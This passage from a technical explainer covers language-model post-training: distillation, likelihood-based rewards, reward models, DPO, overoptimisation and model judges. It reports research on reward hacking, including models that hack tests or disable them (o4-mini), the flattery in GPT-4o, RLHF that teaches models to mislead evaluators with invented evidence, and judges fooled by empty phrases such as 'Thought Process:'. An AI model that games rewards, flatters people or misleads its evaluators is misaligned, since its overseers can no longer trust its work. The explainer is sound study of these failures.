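| The same mix, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Qwen3-8B itself generated the chat examples, which were included to preserve its behaviour. No mixture fully restored instruction following, and neither did limiting the update with low-rank adaptation. Reinforcement learning has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Thinking Machines cites a 2025 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues that found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but adds that reinforcement learning cannot teach new knowledge well.

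One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on text that it already finds probable. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, make this precise for learning to solve problems. They take the ideal training data to be the model's own outputs, restricted to correct ones. Raising the likelihood of samples from that distribution raises the model's log-probability of success in expectation. The distance from a single supplied solution r to this ideal is

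log(p / π(r))

where p is the model's probability of success and π(r) is its probability of writing r. Suppose the model succeeds 1% of the time and would write the supplied solution with probability e⁻²⁰⁰. The distance is then about 195, in natural-log units. Every token that the model would not have chosen adds to it, whether or not that token matters to the solution.

A compromise is to give the model only the beginning of the solution. Wang and colleagues' method lets the model continue from there and uses the whole solution only if no continuation passes the checker. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B trained with it solved 67.3% and 70.0% of problems within 12 attempts, the best results among the methods compared. Their accuracy per attempt was slightly below that of the strongest alternative.

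Training a model on its own outputs is not enough to prevent forgetting if those outputs are sampled only once. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B this way, instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution, so the first updates change the model and the remaining samples no longer match it. Reinforcement learning avoids this by drawing new samples from the updated model.

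Comparing how well the two methods generalise is harder, because reinforcement learning also spreads unwanted habits. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B picked up the habit of hacking from supplied text. On a new task, HumanEval, it hacked in about 3% of passing solutions after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which is usually stronger. In the ordinary form, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, and so inherits the problem of exposure bias. On-policy distillation has the student write its own rollouts and uses the teacher to grade every token. For each token, the teacher computes the probability that it would have given that token in the same position, and the training software sets

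advantage = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher would have given it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59. The average advantage over the student's samples is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher). Reverse KL penalises the student most for favouring tokens the teacher finds very unlikely, whereas cross-entropy on the teacher's text penalises it most for giving low probability to tokens the teacher produces.

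Thinking Machines illustrates the grading with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The grading gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens. A checker that graded only the final answer would have lowered the probability of every token equally.

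Such detailed feedback greatly reduces the computation needed for training. Thinking Machines started with a Qwen3-8B-Base model that had been fine-tuned on 400,000 teacher solutions and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million solutions to reach 70%. That would take about 30 times as much computation as distillation if the teacher had to write the solutions, or 9 times as much if they already existed. The Qwen team reported that a similar model reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

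These comparisons leave out the computation needed to create the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the model it had started from. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps, while distillation took fewer than 10 and used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. But distillation could not begin until reinforcement learning had produced the teacher. Thinking Machines interprets reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies, and distillation as a shortcut for learning a strategy once the search has found it.

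The Thinking Machines post calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the student's behaviour is probable under the teacher. This measures only how closely the student matches the teacher, so a teacher that occasionally disabled tests, as o4-mini has done, could pass on the habit without raising the loss. The student also has to produce tokens like the teacher's some of the time, so Thinking Machines began with ordinary fine-tuning.

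### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Likelihood can also serve as a reward when a developer has questions with known answers but no reliable checker. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning, z, in response to a question, x. The software then appends the reference answer, y*, and computes the reward, π(y* | x, z), which is the probability the policy gives to that answer after that reasoning.

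When only one answer string is right, the reward has the same expected value as exact matching. With exact matching, the policy samples an answer y after the reasoning and receives 1 if y = y* and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for that reasoning is

Σ π(y | x, z) · 1[y = y*] = π(y* | x, z)

because every term in the sum is zero except the one for y*. Exact matching estimates this number from one sampled answer, while VeriFree computes it directly. Averaging over the possible reasoning leaves the two objectives equal, so their expected gradients are equal too.

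VeriFree also removes the variance that comes from sampling an answer. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write reasoning that gives the reference answer a probability of 0.8 or reasoning that gives it 0.2. The exact-match reward and VeriFree's probability reward both average 0.5. The exact-match reward has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between the two pieces of reasoning and 0.16 from the sampled answer. The probability reward has a variance of only 0.09. Similarly, the gradient's variance under exact matching is its variance under VeriFree plus a nonnegative term for the sampled answer.

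The update has one part for the reasoning and another for the answer. The first part makes reasoning more likely if it scored above the other reasoning for the same question. The second applies cross-entropy to the reference answer, weighted by the answer's probability after that reasoning. Two earlier methods always gave the second part full weight. If the reasoning leads to an answer of seven apples when the right answer is six, those methods train the model to write "six" after an argument for seven. Zhou and colleagues suggest this could explain why they did worse than training with a checker.

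They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters that compared each answer with the reference. The scores are for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subject areas:

| Model size | Before training | Model judge | VeriFree |
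|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

The runs with a judge model also included penalties for format and answer length, so the choice of grader may not explain the small differences in results. VeriFree did about as well without a second model to run or exploit. It also improved mathematics scores when the training data contained no mathematics.

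### Why long answers need a logarithm

The limit of seven tokens keeps the reward from becoming too small to learn from. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Better reasoning that raised every token to 0.91 would increase the reward ninefold, but only to about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The natural logarithm of the answer's probability would rise from −21.1 to −18.9, which is a large enough difference to learn from.

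GRPO's division by the standard deviation could restore the scale, but the denominator usually includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, and with rewards this tiny the constant can be larger than the standard deviation. VeriFree's training signal from the reference answer would vanish in any case, because it is weighted by the raw probability.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes its reward by averaging token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the paper's example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. Averaging therefore makes the reward less sensitive to one unexpected synonym, but also to one decisive token. If a 20-token answer depends on a single number, raising that number's probability from 0.01 to 0.99 adds 0.05 to the mean and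 4.6 to the natural logarithm of the product.

*RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that reasoning isn't rewarded when the answer was already easy to predict without it. On Qwen2.5-7B, with 77,000 questions from outside mathematics, it averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based checker and 49.4 for VeriFree, which Yu and colleagues had to reproduce on this model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it beat a rule-based checker by a larger margin, 42.3 to 38.5.

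*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these rewards under the same conditions. It used Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two datasets with long answers. The results below are for Qwen on MATH, which has short answers, and NuminaProof, which has written proofs. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the reference text. A value of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a coin toss at each token.

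| Training signal | MATH, most probable answer | MATH, sampled answer | MATH perplexity | Proof perplexity | Reasoning before proofs, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Exact match | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | – | – |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | 2.77 | 5 |
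| Cross-entropy on answers, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 | 2.77 | 5 |

On short answers, all four rewards worked about equally well when the model gave its most probable answer. When answers were sampled, training on log-probability scored more than 9 points lower than training on raw probability. Llama showed the same pattern. The logarithm severely penalises a policy that gives the reference answer a probability near zero, so the policy learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. The raw-probability reward is almost the same whether the reference answer has a probability of 0.01 or zero, so it favours a policy that concentrates its probability on one answer.

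Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, trained models on the same data with a pass/fail reward and with a log-probability reward. Across mathematics and science benchmarks, the two rewards produced average scores of 31.48% and 31.49%. On general-knowledge benchmarks, models trained with the log-probability reward scored higher, 36.4% to 34.6%. Piao and Park scored each model's most probable answer, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no disadvantage for the log-probability reward when models were scored this way.

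### Vanishing reasoning and uncredited paraphrases

With the log-probability reward, unlike the raw probability, the policy could learn from long proofs, but its reasoning shrank to about five tokens, all of them formatting. Training had turned into ordinary fine-tuning on the reference proofs, with the same perplexity. Perplexity also measures only how well the model predicts the supplied proof, not whether a proof it writes itself is valid.

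Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of this collapse to the untrained model, in which longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. Reinforcement learning therefore favoured short reasoning from the first step. Reasoning length dipped and then recovered on short-answer mathematics, but it never recovered on long answers. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both preserved the reasoning but worsened performance. Teaching the model to write proofs after reasoning, before reinforcement learning began, kept the length stable, but performance only matched that of ordinary fine-tuning.

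The collapse may not be permanent. In a 2025 paper by Tang and colleagues, a related method called JEPO, which takes the logarithm of the average probability over several pieces of reasoning, eventually did better on long answers than fine-tuning did. Their training ran about ten times longer, with larger batches. Reasoning may therefore help with long answers, but require much more compute than with short ones.

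Reference-based rewards also give too little credit to right answers written in a different form. Suppose the reference is "8/5" and one piece of reasoning always leads to the right answer, but the policy writes it as "1.6" 90% of the time, so the reward is 0.1. Another piece of reasoning leads to "8/5" 30% of the time and to a wrong answer otherwise, so it gets 0.3. Training then favours the second, even though it is right less often. Exact string matching would have the same problem, while a checker that accepts any equal number would score the first at 1 and the second at 0.3.

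Zhou and colleagues tested this in mathematics by collecting several equivalent forms of each answer and training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the larger set. Scores improved only slightly, but short mathematical answers have few common forms, and a policy can learn the expected one. A legal argument or a medical explanation can take far more forms, and a probability reward is high only for wording close to the single version in the dataset.

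## Training on a learned reward model

A learned reward model generalises from reviewers' comparisons of other outputs, so it can score a paraphrase highly when a reference-based reward would not. Its scores are less reliable for outputs unlike those the reviewers saw.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually turn reviewers' choices between pairs of outputs into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank items by paired comparisons. It gives each output a score, r, and assumes that the probability of preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

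P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that A is preferred. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises that to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 4 to 98%.

The reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs one number. Its loss is −log P, where P is the probability it assigns to the choice the reviewers made. If response A scores 2 points higher than response B, the loss is 0.13 when the reviewers chose A and 2.13 when they chose B. Fitting a reward model is therefore likelihood training on choices instead of text, and the model reproduces reviewers' consistent mistakes just as a language model reproduces those in its training text.

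The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its predictions. It also fits a single set of scores to all reviewers. An 88% preference for A over B may mean that every reviewer picks A 88% of the time, or that 88% of reviewers always pick A and the rest always pick B. The fitted difference is 2 in both cases, and a policy that maximises the score will produce what the majority prefers.

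### The optimum under a KL penalty

The developer then trains the policy, π, with PPO or GRPO to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all outputs, makes the probabilities add to 1. For each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

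Each output's reference probability is thus multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reference model gives a flawed answer 1% of the time, and the reward model overrates it by 3, while all other answers get the same score:

| β | Factor, exp(3/β) | Probability of the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 163,000 | over 99.9% |

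A rare but excellent answer with the same score would rise by the same amount, so raising β to suppress the flaw also suppresses the improvement.

Checking the reward model on typical outputs may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reward correctly ranks the two common answers, which make up 98% of the reference model's outputs. But the third answer, which is the least acceptable, gets the highest reward, so optimisation moves probability towards it.

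### Direct preference optimisation

DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling from the policy. It starts by solving the formula for the optimum for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Two outputs for the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* and inserting the gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for each pair, where y⁺ is the output reviewers chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)):

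loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

This is a likelihood loss on fixed text, but it only requires the chosen output's probability to rise relative to the rejected one's. Suppose both outputs start at 10% probability, and training lowers the chosen output to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, although the model now writes the chosen output half as often. The lost 14 percentage points of probability moved to outputs that no reviewer compared.

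Researchers call this fall in the chosen output's probability "likelihood displacement". *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), by Noam Razin and others, showed that the lost probability can go to outputs with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely. When Razin's team used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The problem was worst when the two outputs in a pair had similar internal representations, and removing such pairs from the data reduced it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also lists added regularisation and a different preference loss as remedies.

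A policy trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model, because the log-ratio in the loss can score any output. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have the added scoring layer. They trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same data and measured how often each ranked a pair correctly:

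| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar problems | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

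The implicit models did worst when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar. An explicit model scores the network's internal representation of the output, which tends to be similar for outputs that mean the same thing, whereas an implicit model scores the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one word more likely takes probability away from its synonyms. In a smaller experiment with a few handwritten responses, both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%, which means the implicit models almost completely reversed the correct order.

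Implicit models can learn to recognise good outputs without learning to write them, so the need to generate outputs does not explain the gap. Razin and colleagues showed this with a graph puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised correct solutions 99.3% of the time without ever producing one. Explicit models are not always better, and scored about 10 points lower than implicit ones when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code.

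### Overoptimisation

Optimising against a reward model for long enough can make outputs worse by the standard the reward model was meant to represent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-series policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

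They optimised in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score, R, followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Under best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

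Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail for policies that, unlike theirs, could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

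Later work has mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO-type methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. With these methods, the win rate can start to fall before the first pass through the data is complete.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution, and the best achievable gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows roughly as

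√min(log M, K)

Beyond a certain point, a larger KL budget doesn't help without more comparisons, and the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, and the data could not distinguish it from √log M, although √log M fitted better for the larger proxies when labels were noiseless. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. These experiments reweighted or selected existing outputs, and the rule has not yet been tested with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

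### Early stopping, fresh labels and ensembles

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty, though they thought this result might be sensitive to training settings. Early stopping preserves the gain at the peak but cannot raise it. The proxy score also doesn't show where the peak is, so a developer has to find it by checking saved versions of the policy against human judgements not used in training.

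The peak may move if the developer pauses training to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs, trains a new reward model and then continues. If the constants stay the same and the policy covers the same total distance in k rounds, Gao and colleagues' fitted formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. A single round gains b·d at its peak, so four rounds covering the same distance would gain 1 + log 4, or about 2.4, times as much. Gao and colleagues did not run the rounds to test this prediction.

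An ensemble scores an answer with several reward models and gives it a high score only when they agree, for instance by taking the lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), by Coste and co-authors, found that this almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and reduced it in PPO, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein and co-authors, found that ensembles helped, most of all when their members came from separate pre-training runs, but that reward hacking remained because the members shared some errors. For example, if every member overrates long answers, taking the lowest score does not correct the error.

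### When the KL penalty fails

Random error in a reward model isn't enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so quality rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the training data, where a feature that used to indicate quality, such as length, no longer does.

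The size of the rarest errors also matters. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the probability that the reward model overrates an output by more than s is 1/s², and that these errors are unrelated to quality. The policy moves a small share of its probability onto the most overrated outputs:

| Overrated by more than | Share under the reference | Share under the policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
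|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | at least 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | at least 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | at least 1,000 | 0.02 |

The proxy reward grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, and average quality does not change. No value of β prevents this, and Z(x) in the formula for the optimum becomes infinite. With normally distributed errors, by contrast, the gain from exploiting them can't exceed √(2 × KL) standard deviations, so at a divergence of 0.02 the gain is at most 0.2 standard deviations.

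Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also examined the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. The extreme failure is therefore more of a concern for future reward sources than for current ones. Limiting scores to a fixed range also prevents it, though the policy can still end up producing mostly outputs with an error of 3, as in the earlier example.

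### Length, apologies and flattery

Known failures of reward models usually involve features that are easy to produce and often accompany good answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that reducing complex preferences to one number lets such features dominate the score. Adding them is easier for a policy than improving the answer.

Length is the best-known example. Gao and colleagues found that optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for length. In experiments on DPO-type methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not cure overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Correcting for one feature still lets the policy exploit others.

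Some of these features are harder to anticipate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper's remedy is to update the reward model during training using the policy's internal states, which differed clearly between overoptimised and normal outputs.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

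Before release, offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. User approval was a poor check because the update had been trained partly on it, so any bias towards flattery would raise both the training reward and the trial results. OpenAI restored the previous version and said it would treat behavioural problems like this one as reasons to block a launch.

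### Human raters can be misled too

Fresh human labels help only if reviewers can recognise a bad output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes bad outputs harder to recognise. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes for a program, and the researchers compared these judgements with known answers or full test suites.

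Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their work more often:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

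With the task-specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two options did worse than chance. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for.

The programming result is weaker evidence about learned reward models because its reward came from the two easiest unit tests. Wen and colleagues chose these tests to imitate evaluators' habits, and the tests' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The experiments also used models with about 7 billion parameters that are now several generations old. Evaluators with more time, or with help such as a debate between models, might have done better. But evaluators had the same time limits before and after training, so haste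 alone doesn't explain why the errors increased.

Detecting the problem automatically was no easier. A probe that reads a model's internal activity did no better than chance on these outputs, although it had identified deliberately trained deception almost perfectly in earlier work.

### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, which is the share of prepared pairs a model ranks correctly, or 1 minus the selection error. Several studies have found that a more accurate reward model does not reliably produce a better policy. One reason is that benchmarks contain outputs from other models, while in training the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs.

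Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give another reason. Accuracy counts whether the better output scores higher but ignores by how much. Policy-gradient training needs the difference, and it needs it between outputs the policy is likely to write. They call the relevant quantity reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs for a prompt, and prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

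(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.61 and 0.59 and ranks every pair in the benchmark correctly. Another scores them 0.8 and 0.2 but misranks several answers the policy almost never writes. The reward variances are 0.0001 and 0.09, so the minimum training time is nearly ten times as long with the first model, even though it is more accurate. The first model could still work well for training a different policy whose likely outputs it separates more clearly.

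GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but this may not solve the problem because it enlarges noise along with real differences. A random error of 0.02 would be as large as the first model's entire gap. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions held in experiments with standard methods, including GRPO, and models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher variance produced a better policy than training on the ground-truth reward.

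High reward variance makes a policy learn faster, but does not ensure that it learns the intended behavior. For example, a reward model that strongly overrates flattery has high variance on any policy that sometimes flatters. A useful evaluation therefore measures both the reward model's accuracy and its variance on outputs from the policy about to be trained, and repeats both measurements as the policy changes.

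### Scoring the steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished output, so it can penalise a muddled step even if the final answer is right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the usual objective, in which the policy receives a score at the end of each step and maximises the sum of these scores.

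Summing the step scores lets the policy raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. A five-step solution that earns 0.9 per step totals 4.5. Adding ten restatements of facts from the question, each worth 0.95, raises the total to 14 without improving the solution. Every individual score may be correct, since restating a given fact is a valid step.

*Stop Summation* (2025), by Cheng and co-authors, identifies summing the step scores as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. They instead score a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so padding it with extra steps doesn't raise its score. In their experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum matched the reasoning performance of training with an answer checker in about 30% of the training steps.

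Scoring a response by its lowest step score can also reward the wrong behavior, because a response that makes one safe remark without attempting the problem can outscore a full solution with one doubtful step. Checking the final answer removes the incentive to produce such responses. Cheng and co-authors got their best model by adding these checks for only 10% of the training data.

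## Grading with model judges and rubrics

A model judge is a language model that grades a policy's output against standards written in its prompt. It receives the question, the output and either a reference answer or a list of criteria, called a rubric. The training software turns its verdict into a reward. A learned reward model's standards are instead encoded in its parameters, where nobody can read or edit them.

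A judge given a reference answer replies YES if the output's final answer matches it, for a reward of 1, and NO if it doesn't, for a reward of 0. Unlike string matching, a judge can recognise that "1.6" equals "8/5". *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared graders on VerifyBench, a set of answers with human verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded 94% correctly and a rule-based mathematics checker 67%, though some of the answers were text that such a checker isn't designed for. On a harder version, GPT-4o graded 84% correctly and the checker 76%.

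### One medical answer, from criteria to reward

A rubric extends grading to questions that have no single right answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the reward. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. Then

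reward = [ Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria ] / Σ |w|

Suppose a user reports a fever and a stiff neck since the morning and asks what to do. The policy replies that this could be meningitis, that the user should go to an emergency department now, and that they should watch for a rash on the way. An invented rubric for this question might give:

| Criterion | Weight | Fits the answer? | Points |
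|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to seek emergency care now | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Names meningitis as a possible cause | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Mentions both rash and confusion as warning signs | +2 | No, only rash | 0 |
| Suggests waiting at home to see if it passes | −4 | No | 4 |

The reward is 12/14, or 0.86. An empty answer would earn 4/14, or 0.29, because it avoids the bad advice.

This reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric is misspecified. A judge might wrongly credit the third criterion because the answer mentions a rash, which would raise the reward to 1. A better judge would correct that error. But if the answer also claims that vaccinated people can't get meningitis, which is false and dangerous, even a perfect judge would still award 0.86, because no criterion covers the claim. Only a change to the rubric can correct this second error.

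### Answers with no content

Judges can misapply even the simple instruction to compare an answer with a reference. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed while they were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The model's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small KL penalty. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the phrase "Thought Process:". The judge accepted about 90% of its outputs.

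They then gave ten empty or generic responses to a range of judges, along with real questions and reference answers. The responses included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The table shows how often each judge accepted them across five datasets, and how accurately it graded ordinary answers on VerifyBench:

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
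|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A judge's accuracy on real answers barely predicted how often it would accept empty phrases as correct. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o graded real answers equally well, but Qwen accepted empty phrases more than four times as often. These judges are now old, and newer ones may reject these particular phrases.

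Among Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with relatively few false positives, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. A test on GSM8K supports this, since removing the question from the prompt cut the 72B judge's false positive rate from 88% to zero. On a dataset of general reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and many such answers can't be judged without the question. Having the judge reason step by step and vote five times was an unreliable fix, which lowered the 72B judge's average false positive rate from 67% to 51% but raised the 7B judge's from 13% to 40%.

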